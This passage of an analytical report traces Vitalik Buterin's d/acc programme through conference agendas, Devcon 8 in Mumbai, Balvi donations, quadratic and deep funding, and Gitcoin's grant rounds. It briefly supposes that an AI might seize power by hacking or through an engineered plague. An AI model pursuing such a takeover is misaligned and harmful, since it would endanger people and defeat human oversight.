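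Apart from Buterin, the most regular participant was Openwater, which makes open-source medical devices and had a speaker at all five days. Its Berkeley talk was about a platform for "fighting disease and BCI" (brain-computer interfaces), but the titles of its Singapore and Buenos Aires talks mentioned only disease. The rest of the programme also moved away from neurotechnology. Bangkok and Berkeley each had a block of five neurotechnology talks, but the last two agendas had no such block, and open hardware became much more prominent.

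### Counting the talks

The Singapore agenda has 22 talks after the welcome. The Buenos Aires agenda has three panels and 25 talks, including the host's guide to the day. The table excludes the panels and sorts the talks into Buterin's four kinds of defence, based on each talk's title and the speaker's organisation.

| Main subject | Singapore | Buenos Aires | Examples |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Physical defence | 2 | 2 | Urban food growing, regenerative farming |
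| Biological defence | 3 | 4 | Air monitors, detecting airborne pathogens, long Covid |
| Cyber defence | 6 | 9 | Open chips, encrypted computing, secure phones |
| Information defence | 2 | 2 | Detecting deepfakes, prediction markets |
| General or none of these | 9 | 8 | Introductions, language models, a blockchain game |
| Total | 22 | 25 | |

Cyber defence accounts for 15 of the 30 talks that fit one of the four kinds. The events were for people who work on cryptography, so the balance of the programme reflected the audience's existing skills more than any ranking of dangers. Physical defence has four talks only if the category is read generously, to include growing food locally because it makes a town less dependent on supply chains. Other readers could reasonably move several talks between rows. For example, an identity system for people and AI agents might count as information defence.

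Several of the cyber talks dealt with trusted execution environments (TEEs), sealed parts of a chip that run programs without letting even the machine's owner see or change what happens inside. Users must normally trust the manufacturer's claim that the seal works. Speakers in both cities presented a "trustless" version meant to reduce that dependence. Another Buenos Aires talk covered oblivious RAM, which hides the pattern in which a program reads its memory. Encryption alone doesn't hide this pattern, so if a hospital's computer fetches the same encrypted record whenever a cancer specialist logs in, an observer can guess what the record concerns without decrypting it.

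The risk from advanced AI, which had worried Buterin most in 2023, got very little explicit attention. The four agendas that give session titles list 117 sessions, including panels, and only two mention AI safety in their titles. One was an eight-minute talk in Bangkok on what neuroscience could contribute, and the other was the government technologist's ten-minute session in Singapore. The title of a Berkeley talk on "smart, safe, governable robots" comes close to mentioning it. No title in Buenos Aires mentioned AI.

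Talk titles can understate how much a talk bears on AI risk. By Buterin's reasoning, a talk about secure chips or clean air is also about AI risk, because an AI might seize power by hacking or with an engineered plague. His proposed pause on large computers would also need chips that no government could secretly override. Titles also don't show what speakers said about AI in passing, how many people listened, or what anyone did afterwards.

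Even so, no title on the three later agendas mentions legal liability or the hardware pause, the two measures Buterin had proposed in January 2025. The d/acc days promoted the part of his programme that engineers can build, with little visible attention to measures that need legislation.

### Devcon 8 in Mumbai

Devcon took place in Mumbai from 3 to 6 November 2026. Community groups ran 14 "hubs", each a space devoted to one subject for all four days. Devcon (2026) chose them from 32 proposals, the most for any Devcon so far. None of the 14 had d/acc in its name.

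The hub names are poor evidence of a decline. None of the 14 hubs that the Ethereum Foundation featured before Bangkok in 2024 had d/acc in its name either, even though the first d/acc day took place that year as a separate session.

Several Mumbai hubs, including those for privacy, prediction markets, open-source software and decentralized science, covered the same topics as the d/acc days. According to the security hub's announcement, Ethereum lost over $1 billion to hacks in the first half of 2026, across more than 200 incidents. Another hub examined how information can leak from the network even when the applications running on it are secure. The ZuZone hub brought together founders of pop-up cities and permanent communities in the Zuzalu tradition to compare their experience of trying out forms of government in these places.

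The organisers used a different term for all this: CROPS, short for censorship resistance, open source, privacy and security. The India hub taught one of the four on each day of the conference. Devcon's *Application guidelines* added capture resistance, roughly the ability to keep any one party from taking control, and said alignment with these properties would be "a decisive criterion" in choosing talks.

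CROPS and d/acc overlap, but CROPS is a list of properties that a system should have, whereas d/acc depends on whether a technology helps defenders more than attackers. An open-source hacking tool that nobody can censor or trace could do well on CROPS and still fail d/acc. An air filter is a model d/acc technology, though censorship resistance and privacy hardly apply to it. Replacing d/acc with CROPS keeps the decentralized half and drops most of the defensive half, which is nearly the opposite of what Clifford did with def/acc. The "security" in CROPS retains some of the defence, mainly for people who use the system.

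The wider programme left space for subjects that CROPS doesn't cover. Before the conference, Devcon published a list of suggested talks that included open hardware, formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification), local energy and mesh networks that keep working when the internet fails. Clean air was listed near the end, on a single line with longevity and community laboratories, whereas the block on disease had filled more than a quarter of the programme on the d/acc day in Bangkok. The list doesn't show which talks were scheduled, but it indicates that the organisers expected only marginal interest in biological defence.

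Zac Williamson, a co-founder of the privacy company Aztec, promoted privacy under different labels in Bangkok and Singapore. On the morning of the Bangkok d/acc day, he gave a keynote on Devcon's main stage called "Make Ethereum Cypherpunk Again", after a movement that has promoted privacy through cryptography since the 1990s. In Singapore ten months later, he presented privacy "as d/acc for Individual Sovereignty". In 2026 Devcon highlighted him among the speakers at a conference that favoured CROPS.

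Audrey Tang, who took part in the d/acc day in Taipei, also spoke in Mumbai. In her talk, which Devcon archived as "Civic AI for Self-Governing Communities", the audience voted on the questions she would answer. The talk fits Buterin's interest in tools that draw on many people's judgement, but its description doesn't mention d/acc. Edmund Edgar's talk, "ATProto/Bluesky", covered another familiar theme, a system that lets people keep their social media data in a store they control. Two talks can't show whether other speakers in Mumbai used the name d/acc, and it is unclear whether anyone held a full d/acc day in 2026. The hubs and the selection rules suggest that Ethereum's organisers had absorbed d/acc's digital subjects into their ordinary programme, where those subjects no longer needed a separate label.

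The name survived in smaller gatherings that Buterin did not host. Before Devcon in Mumbai, K is for Koss and three co-hosts invited builders and educators to *d/acc Salon* to turn the philosophy into practical projects suited to India, and 24 people signed up. A companion event, *Cosmolocal Road to Ethereum's Devcon India*, drew ten. Its hosts wanted to discuss how a large international conference could bring lasting "d/acc framed" benefits to the people who live where it is held.

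## Grants and donations for defensive technology, up to 2026

Buterin argued in January 2025 that d/acc needs strong public goods funding because minimising central control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". He accepted that some open-source businesses succeed, including several that had received grants from his fund, Balvi, but argued that others would need continuing support.

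Buterin also took seriously the objections to such funding that governments have used public goods to justify heavy-handed planning, and that donors may reward whatever sounds good or whoever has the right friends. He wanted a way to distribute money that would be nearly as accurate and open to newcomers as a market. The largest known sums for the technologies d/acc favours, however, were donations from Buterin himself.

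### Balvi and Kanro

Sandeep Nailwal, co-founder of the blockchain company Polygon, started a charity called Crypto Relief in April 2021, during India's second wave of Covid. In May Buterin donated $1 billion worth of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu to it. According to Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research*, Crypto Relief returned $100 million to him in January 2022 so that he could choose projects himself.

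Buterin co-founded Balvi to spend that money. In the announcement, which an effective altruism forum reproduced as *Vitalik creates USD100m org to fund covid science and relief*, he promised to fund riskier projects with higher potential rewards, including vaccines, air filtration and testing. He also gives to biosecurity and public health through Kanro.

Asparouhova (2023), surveying new ways to fund early-stage science, classed Balvi as a rapid-grant programme that gave up to $4 million at a time. Early recipients included an outbreak-detection tool at the University of New South Wales and a research group run by long Covid patients. Balvi pays in cryptocurrency, which many laboratories can't accept. The Patient-Led Research Fund told applicants with this problem to find a non-profit that would take the cryptocurrency and pass on ordinary money. Two charities offered to do this for no more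 than the exchange fee.

Balvi says it looks for Covid projects that other funders overlook because they are too early, too unusual or unlikely to make money, according to BetaKit's *Vitalik Buterin fund gives financial booster shot to doctor's startup*. If it finds them, its grants pay for defensive work that would otherwise go unfunded.

Asparouhova reported that RaDVaC, a group developing open-source vaccines, had raised nearly $3 million from several donors, including Balvi, and would need roughly ten times as much for a clinical trial. Drug companies usually sponsor trials, but they had little reason to pay for a vaccine they could not own. RaDVaC also had a grant from a programme that the blogger Scott Alexander ran and Buterin helped fund.

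The case is weaker for Openwater, the maker of open-source medical devices that spoke at all five d/acc days. In August 2024 Openwater announced that it had raised $100 million in total, and named Khosla Ventures, Esther Dyson and Peter Gabriel among its investors, but not Buterin. An article about the company is titled *Meet The Open Hardware Startup Backed by $50 Million from Vitalik Buterin*, but that figure is unconfirmed and would be more than twelve times the largest grant size Asparouhova listed for Balvi. The money may have been an investment rather than a gift, since Balvi describes itself as making both. Either way, Openwater could also raise money from ordinary venture capitalists.

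Kevin Owocki, who leads the crypto grants organisation Gitcoin, lists Openwater as a Balvi grantee, along with Varro, which makes sensors for airborne pathogens. In *d/acc Market Map*, Owocki (2026) put the combined giving of Balvi and Kanro at more than $400 million but did not break the total down by fund or year.

Public announcements account for about half of Owocki's total. In June 2023, after the first $100 million, Nailwal handed over another $90 million from the original donation and Buterin promised $10 million of his own. This brought commitments to $200 million five months before the essay that introduced d/acc, so the label can't have attracted this money, even if Balvi paid some of it out later. The rest of the total is unconfirmed and undated, so it is impossible to say how much followed the essay.

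Balvi's approach also predates the term "d/acc". In January 2023, Asparouhova described the fund's preference for decentralized, collaborative projects that could grow beyond the original grantees. Buterin thanked "Balvi volunteers" for reviewing his 2025 essay. The fund probably had at least as much influence on the philosophy as the reverse.

### Sharing out a pool by counting donors

Balvi depends on the judgement of Buterin and his advisers. Quadratic funding, which he helped to develop and Gitcoin has used for years, tries to spread that judgement across many small donors. Sponsors provide a matching pool, the public donates to individual projects, and a formula divides the pool. If a project receives donations c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, its ideal total is:

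**F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²**

A project's ideal match is its ideal total minus what donors gave. Suppose three projects each collect $100, their ideal matches add up to $5,800, and the pool holds $580. The pool covers a tenth of the ideal matches, so each project gets a tenth of its own.

| Donations | Ideal total | Ideal match | Match from a $580 pool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 gifts of $2 | $5,000 | $4,900 | $490 |
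| 10 gifts of $10 | $1,000 | $900 | $90 |
| 1 gift of $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

The formula addresses the problem Nielsen raised about safety, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. If a project helps fifty people equally, each receives only a fiftieth of the benefit and has little reason to donate. Under the formula, once all fifty have given $2 each, an extra cent from any one of them raises the ideal total by about 50 cents. Each donor then has roughly the same incentive to give as if they received the whole benefit. A small matching pool weakens this incentive considerably.

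The formula is also easy to cheat. If a project's only donor gives $100 from one account, the ideal match is zero, but if that donor gives $2 from each of fifty accounts, it rises to $4,900. Quadratic funding therefore needs a reliable way to check that each donor is a different person.

Buterin wrote that even with honest donors, quadratic funding easily becomes a popularity contest in which projects spend a lot of effort on campaigning. Apps that people see every day do well, while background code that thousands of programs rely on may get nothing. Gitcoin's advice to applicants for its October 2025 round supports his point. Gitcoin told them to campaign across three social networks and reminded them that fifty $2 supporters would attract far more matching money than one $100 supporter.

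Optimism, another Ethereum project, had tried giving the decision to a smaller group of expert voters. Buterin thought this made popularity matter less but friendship with the voters matter more.

### Deep funding

"Deep funding" is his attempt to avoid both problems. It is based on the observation that people are bad at valuing things in isolation. In a study he cited, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number of birds was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Under deep funding, jurors answer a narrower question, such as which of two projects contributed more to a particular result, and by how much.

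The answers help build a map of which projects depend on which others. If a code library deserves half the credit for a successful app, and a smaller tool deserves a fifth of the credit for the library, the tool deserves a tenth of the credit for the app. Few users would have heard of the tool, so it would probably do badly in a popular vote.

A large map contains far too many links for people to judge them all, so each juror gets a small random sample and can spend time on it. Anyone may submit an AI model that estimates all the links, and the final result is the weighted mixture of models that best fits the jurors' answers. Buterin described the AI models as the engine and the humans as the steering wheel.

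This should make campaigning less useful, since a project can't know which jurors will assess it or what they will compare it with. Deep funding still needs good jurors, because the models learn any mistakes the jurors share. Someone also has to choose the result that jurors trace credit for and judge whether it is defensive, since deep funding could divide the credit for a hacking tool as carefully as for a vaccine. In Gitcoin's October 2025 round, the organisers used deep funding for core Ethereum developer tools.

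### The privacy round of October 2025

That round, Gitcoin Grants 24, had separate sections for different problems. None of the sections described on the round's page had d/acc in its name, but one funded privacy tools, which fall under what Buterin calls cyber defence. The organisers' report on the privacy section's results, published by Gitcoin, doesn't mention d/acc either.

The organisers accepted 93 of 121 applications. Voters cast 7,427 votes, and the community donated about $13,000. Including money from sponsors, the section raised 35.41 WETH, a token worth the same as Ethereum's currency, ether. That is about $140,000 at an ether price of $4,000, close to the price that month, so community donors would have supplied less than a tenth of the money.

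Dev3pack, an education project, received the most, at 6.4368 WETH, or 18% of the total. WoCo received the least, at 0.0016 WETH, or about $6. One developer reported earning $22 for finishing 69th. Sums this small may encourage a volunteer, but they can't pay for development.

The organisers tried to prevent a popularity contest by keeping votes secret. They used MACI, a cryptographic voting system that also stops voters from proving how they voted, so a vote buyer can't check how the seller voted. A separate service checked that each voter was human. These measures dealt with fake accounts and with people following the crowd, but the organisers admitted that a project with a large, well-organised community could still have swung the vote, and they did not know whether this had happened.

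Privote helped to run the section and supplied its website. It also competed in the section and won what the organisers called "a good chunk of funding". Voters decided how much it received, but the operators had screened the applicants. People who already suspect that public goods funding favours insiders will find this arrangement hard to defend.

It is doubtful whether the section increased the amount of defensive work. The organisers meant to reward projects that had already built something, and turned away some that lacked a prototype or documentation. Such payments can help a team continue, but the team finished the rewarded work without them. The organisers mainly regretted raising too little matching money, having announced the section only a few weeks before it opened. They cited an estimate that investors had put $161.6 million into privacy projects in the first half of 2025.

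### Owocki's map

Gitcoin began using the d/acc name more prominently the following year. Owocki published his Market Map in February 2026 to show where working systems for defensive acceleration already existed. One of its axes runs from "atoms" to "bits", or from physical to digital technology, and the other is Buterin's line from "survive" to "thrive".

The physical examples on Owocki's map include Balvi, local energy networks and RISC-V, an open design for the basic instructions that a computer chip follows. The digital ones include the messaging service Signal and Polymarket, where people bet on future events. Owocki also included quadratic funding and Gitcoin Passport, an identity system that helps keep fake accounts out of grant rounds. All of these existed before Buterin's essay, so the map shows what one supporter thinks d/acc covers but offers little evidence of what the idea caused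 people to build.

It is hard to tell what the map would exclude. Owocki defined d/acc as favouring defence over offence, but the three questions he ended with were whether a technology distributes power, reduces reliance on central chokepoints and keeps working under attack. Ransomware that survives when police seize its servers could pass all three. RISC-V chips could go into a missile as easily as into an air monitor. The questions do exclude some closed products, such as a proprietary vaccine, but Owocki also cited EF's def/acc cohort as a sign of progress, and EF had not required openness.

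The breadth also suits Gitcoin, which has spent years building systems for allocating money. Owocki argued that such systems are a "strategic lever" because they determine which defensive technologies get built. He may be right, but by his account a grant to improve Gitcoin's systems would count as d/acc.

### "d/acc has a funding problem"

Five weeks later, in *The d/acc Ecosystem*, Owocki was much less satisfied. He called d/acc "a banner without an army" and said that nobody had mapped the field comprehensively, vetted its projects or built a way to fund them. He proposed checking whether each project's product would work, whether it would really help defenders if it did, and whether the project could keep going financially.

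The second check would narrow the map considerably. A deepfake detector, for example, can help someone make better deepfakes, because they can keep adjusting a fake until the detector misses it. In *d/acc Ecosystem*, another version of the article, Owocki (2026) asked evaluators to name the specific threat, weigh how much a technology would also help attackers, and consider whether ordinary people could afford and use it. He acknowledged that a disaster that didn't happen is hard to measure and suggested paying for proven results where possible, though proving that a pandemic sensor works could mean waiting for a pandemic.

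Owocki wanted several kinds of funding, with venture capital going to companies that have a clear way to earn revenue and donations going to open standards and research that will never earn any. He warned that a defensive technology with only one funder is fragile. This is a fair concern about d/acc as a whole, given how much of the traceable money came from Buterin.

He proposed a single organisation to vet projects, bring funders together and serve as the "central coordination point" for d/acc. He said nobody else was in a position to do it, evidently with Gitcoin in mind. Letting a central body decide what counts as defensive conflicts somewhat with the distrust of central bodies in d/acc thinking, though an open process might limit the danger.

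### Gitcoin's d/acc campaign

Gitcoin was planning a grants programme under the d/acc name for 2026. It told its members that its budget for the year listed d/acc among the themes around which it would build coalitions. Early that year, Mathilda DV.eth (2026) proposed in *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* that Gitcoin end its large general rounds and spend the year on d/acc alone. Under the proposal, Gitcoin would run three to five campaigns on particular problems, with partners at least matching its money, and would pay projects as they reached agreed milestones. It aimed to launch the programme in May.

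One reason the proposal gave for choosing d/acc was that it was "the current meta within the Ethereum ecosystem". "Meta" is gamers' slang for the strategy that currently works best, and crypto traders use it for whatever theme is attracting attention. Buterin wanted public goods funding for work that can't earn a return, whereas Gitcoin now hoped to share in the profits of what it funded, and one of its goals was to return money to holders of its token.

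A forum member read the plan as offering $150,000 in matching money for all the campaigns and thought this was low compared with Gitcoin's running costs. MathildaDV (2026), in *Gitcoin DAO*, reported operating expenditure of $159,891 for the first quarter alone.

Other members tried to widen the theme before the first campaign started. A reply titled *The Case for Localism as a Core Sub-Domain of d/acc* argued that credit unions, community land trusts and local currencies are "economic defense infrastructure" because they help a town keep functioning when larger systems fail. It put the assets of the world's credit unions at $3.8 trillion. If credit unions count as d/acc, the movement is already very large and has no obvious need for Gitcoin's $150,000.

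In its first-quarter report, Gitcoin still promised a d/acc relaunch in the second quarter, but it also announced a new conviction about an "AI livelihood crisis". In June Gitcoin (2026) asked its community to support a turn towards resilience against job losses, monopoly and other harms from AI. The post did not mention d/acc, though its concern about concentrated power overlaps with Buterin's. By July Gitcoin (2026) was planning a local platform, starting in one city, to help professionals who had lost their jobs to AI find work and support one another. Its monthly updates were later renamed Techne, and the October update announced a pilot and a launch date. At the end of November, the recent discussions listed on Gitcoin's forum index included no d/acc campaign. The d/acc programme does not appear to have paid any grants.

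### Defensive grants under other names

No other grant round is known to have used d/acc in its name, but some funders continued to support similar work. Gitcoin's voters approved a pilot with Octant, which runs crypto vaults that earn a return. As Mathildadv.eth describes it in *Gitcoin × Octant Yield-Powered Matching Pilot*, Gitcoin would deposit part of its matching pool, Octant would match the deposit, and only the earnings would go to grants. At a 4% return, a $1 million deposit would provide $40,000 a year. The pilot does not reserve this money for defensive technology.

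The Ethereum Foundation's grants were closer to d/acc in substance. In late 2024 it joined three security groups to pay individuals six-month stipends for work that protects Ethereum as a whole. Its *ETH Rangers Program Recap* (2026) describes the stipends as support for independent security work and as recognition for people with a proven record of it. Some recipients might well have continued without the money. In August 2026 the Ethereum Foundation announced support for WEBCAT, a Freedom of the Press Foundation project, under an initiative called Trillion Dollar Security, according to its *Funding Coordination* page.
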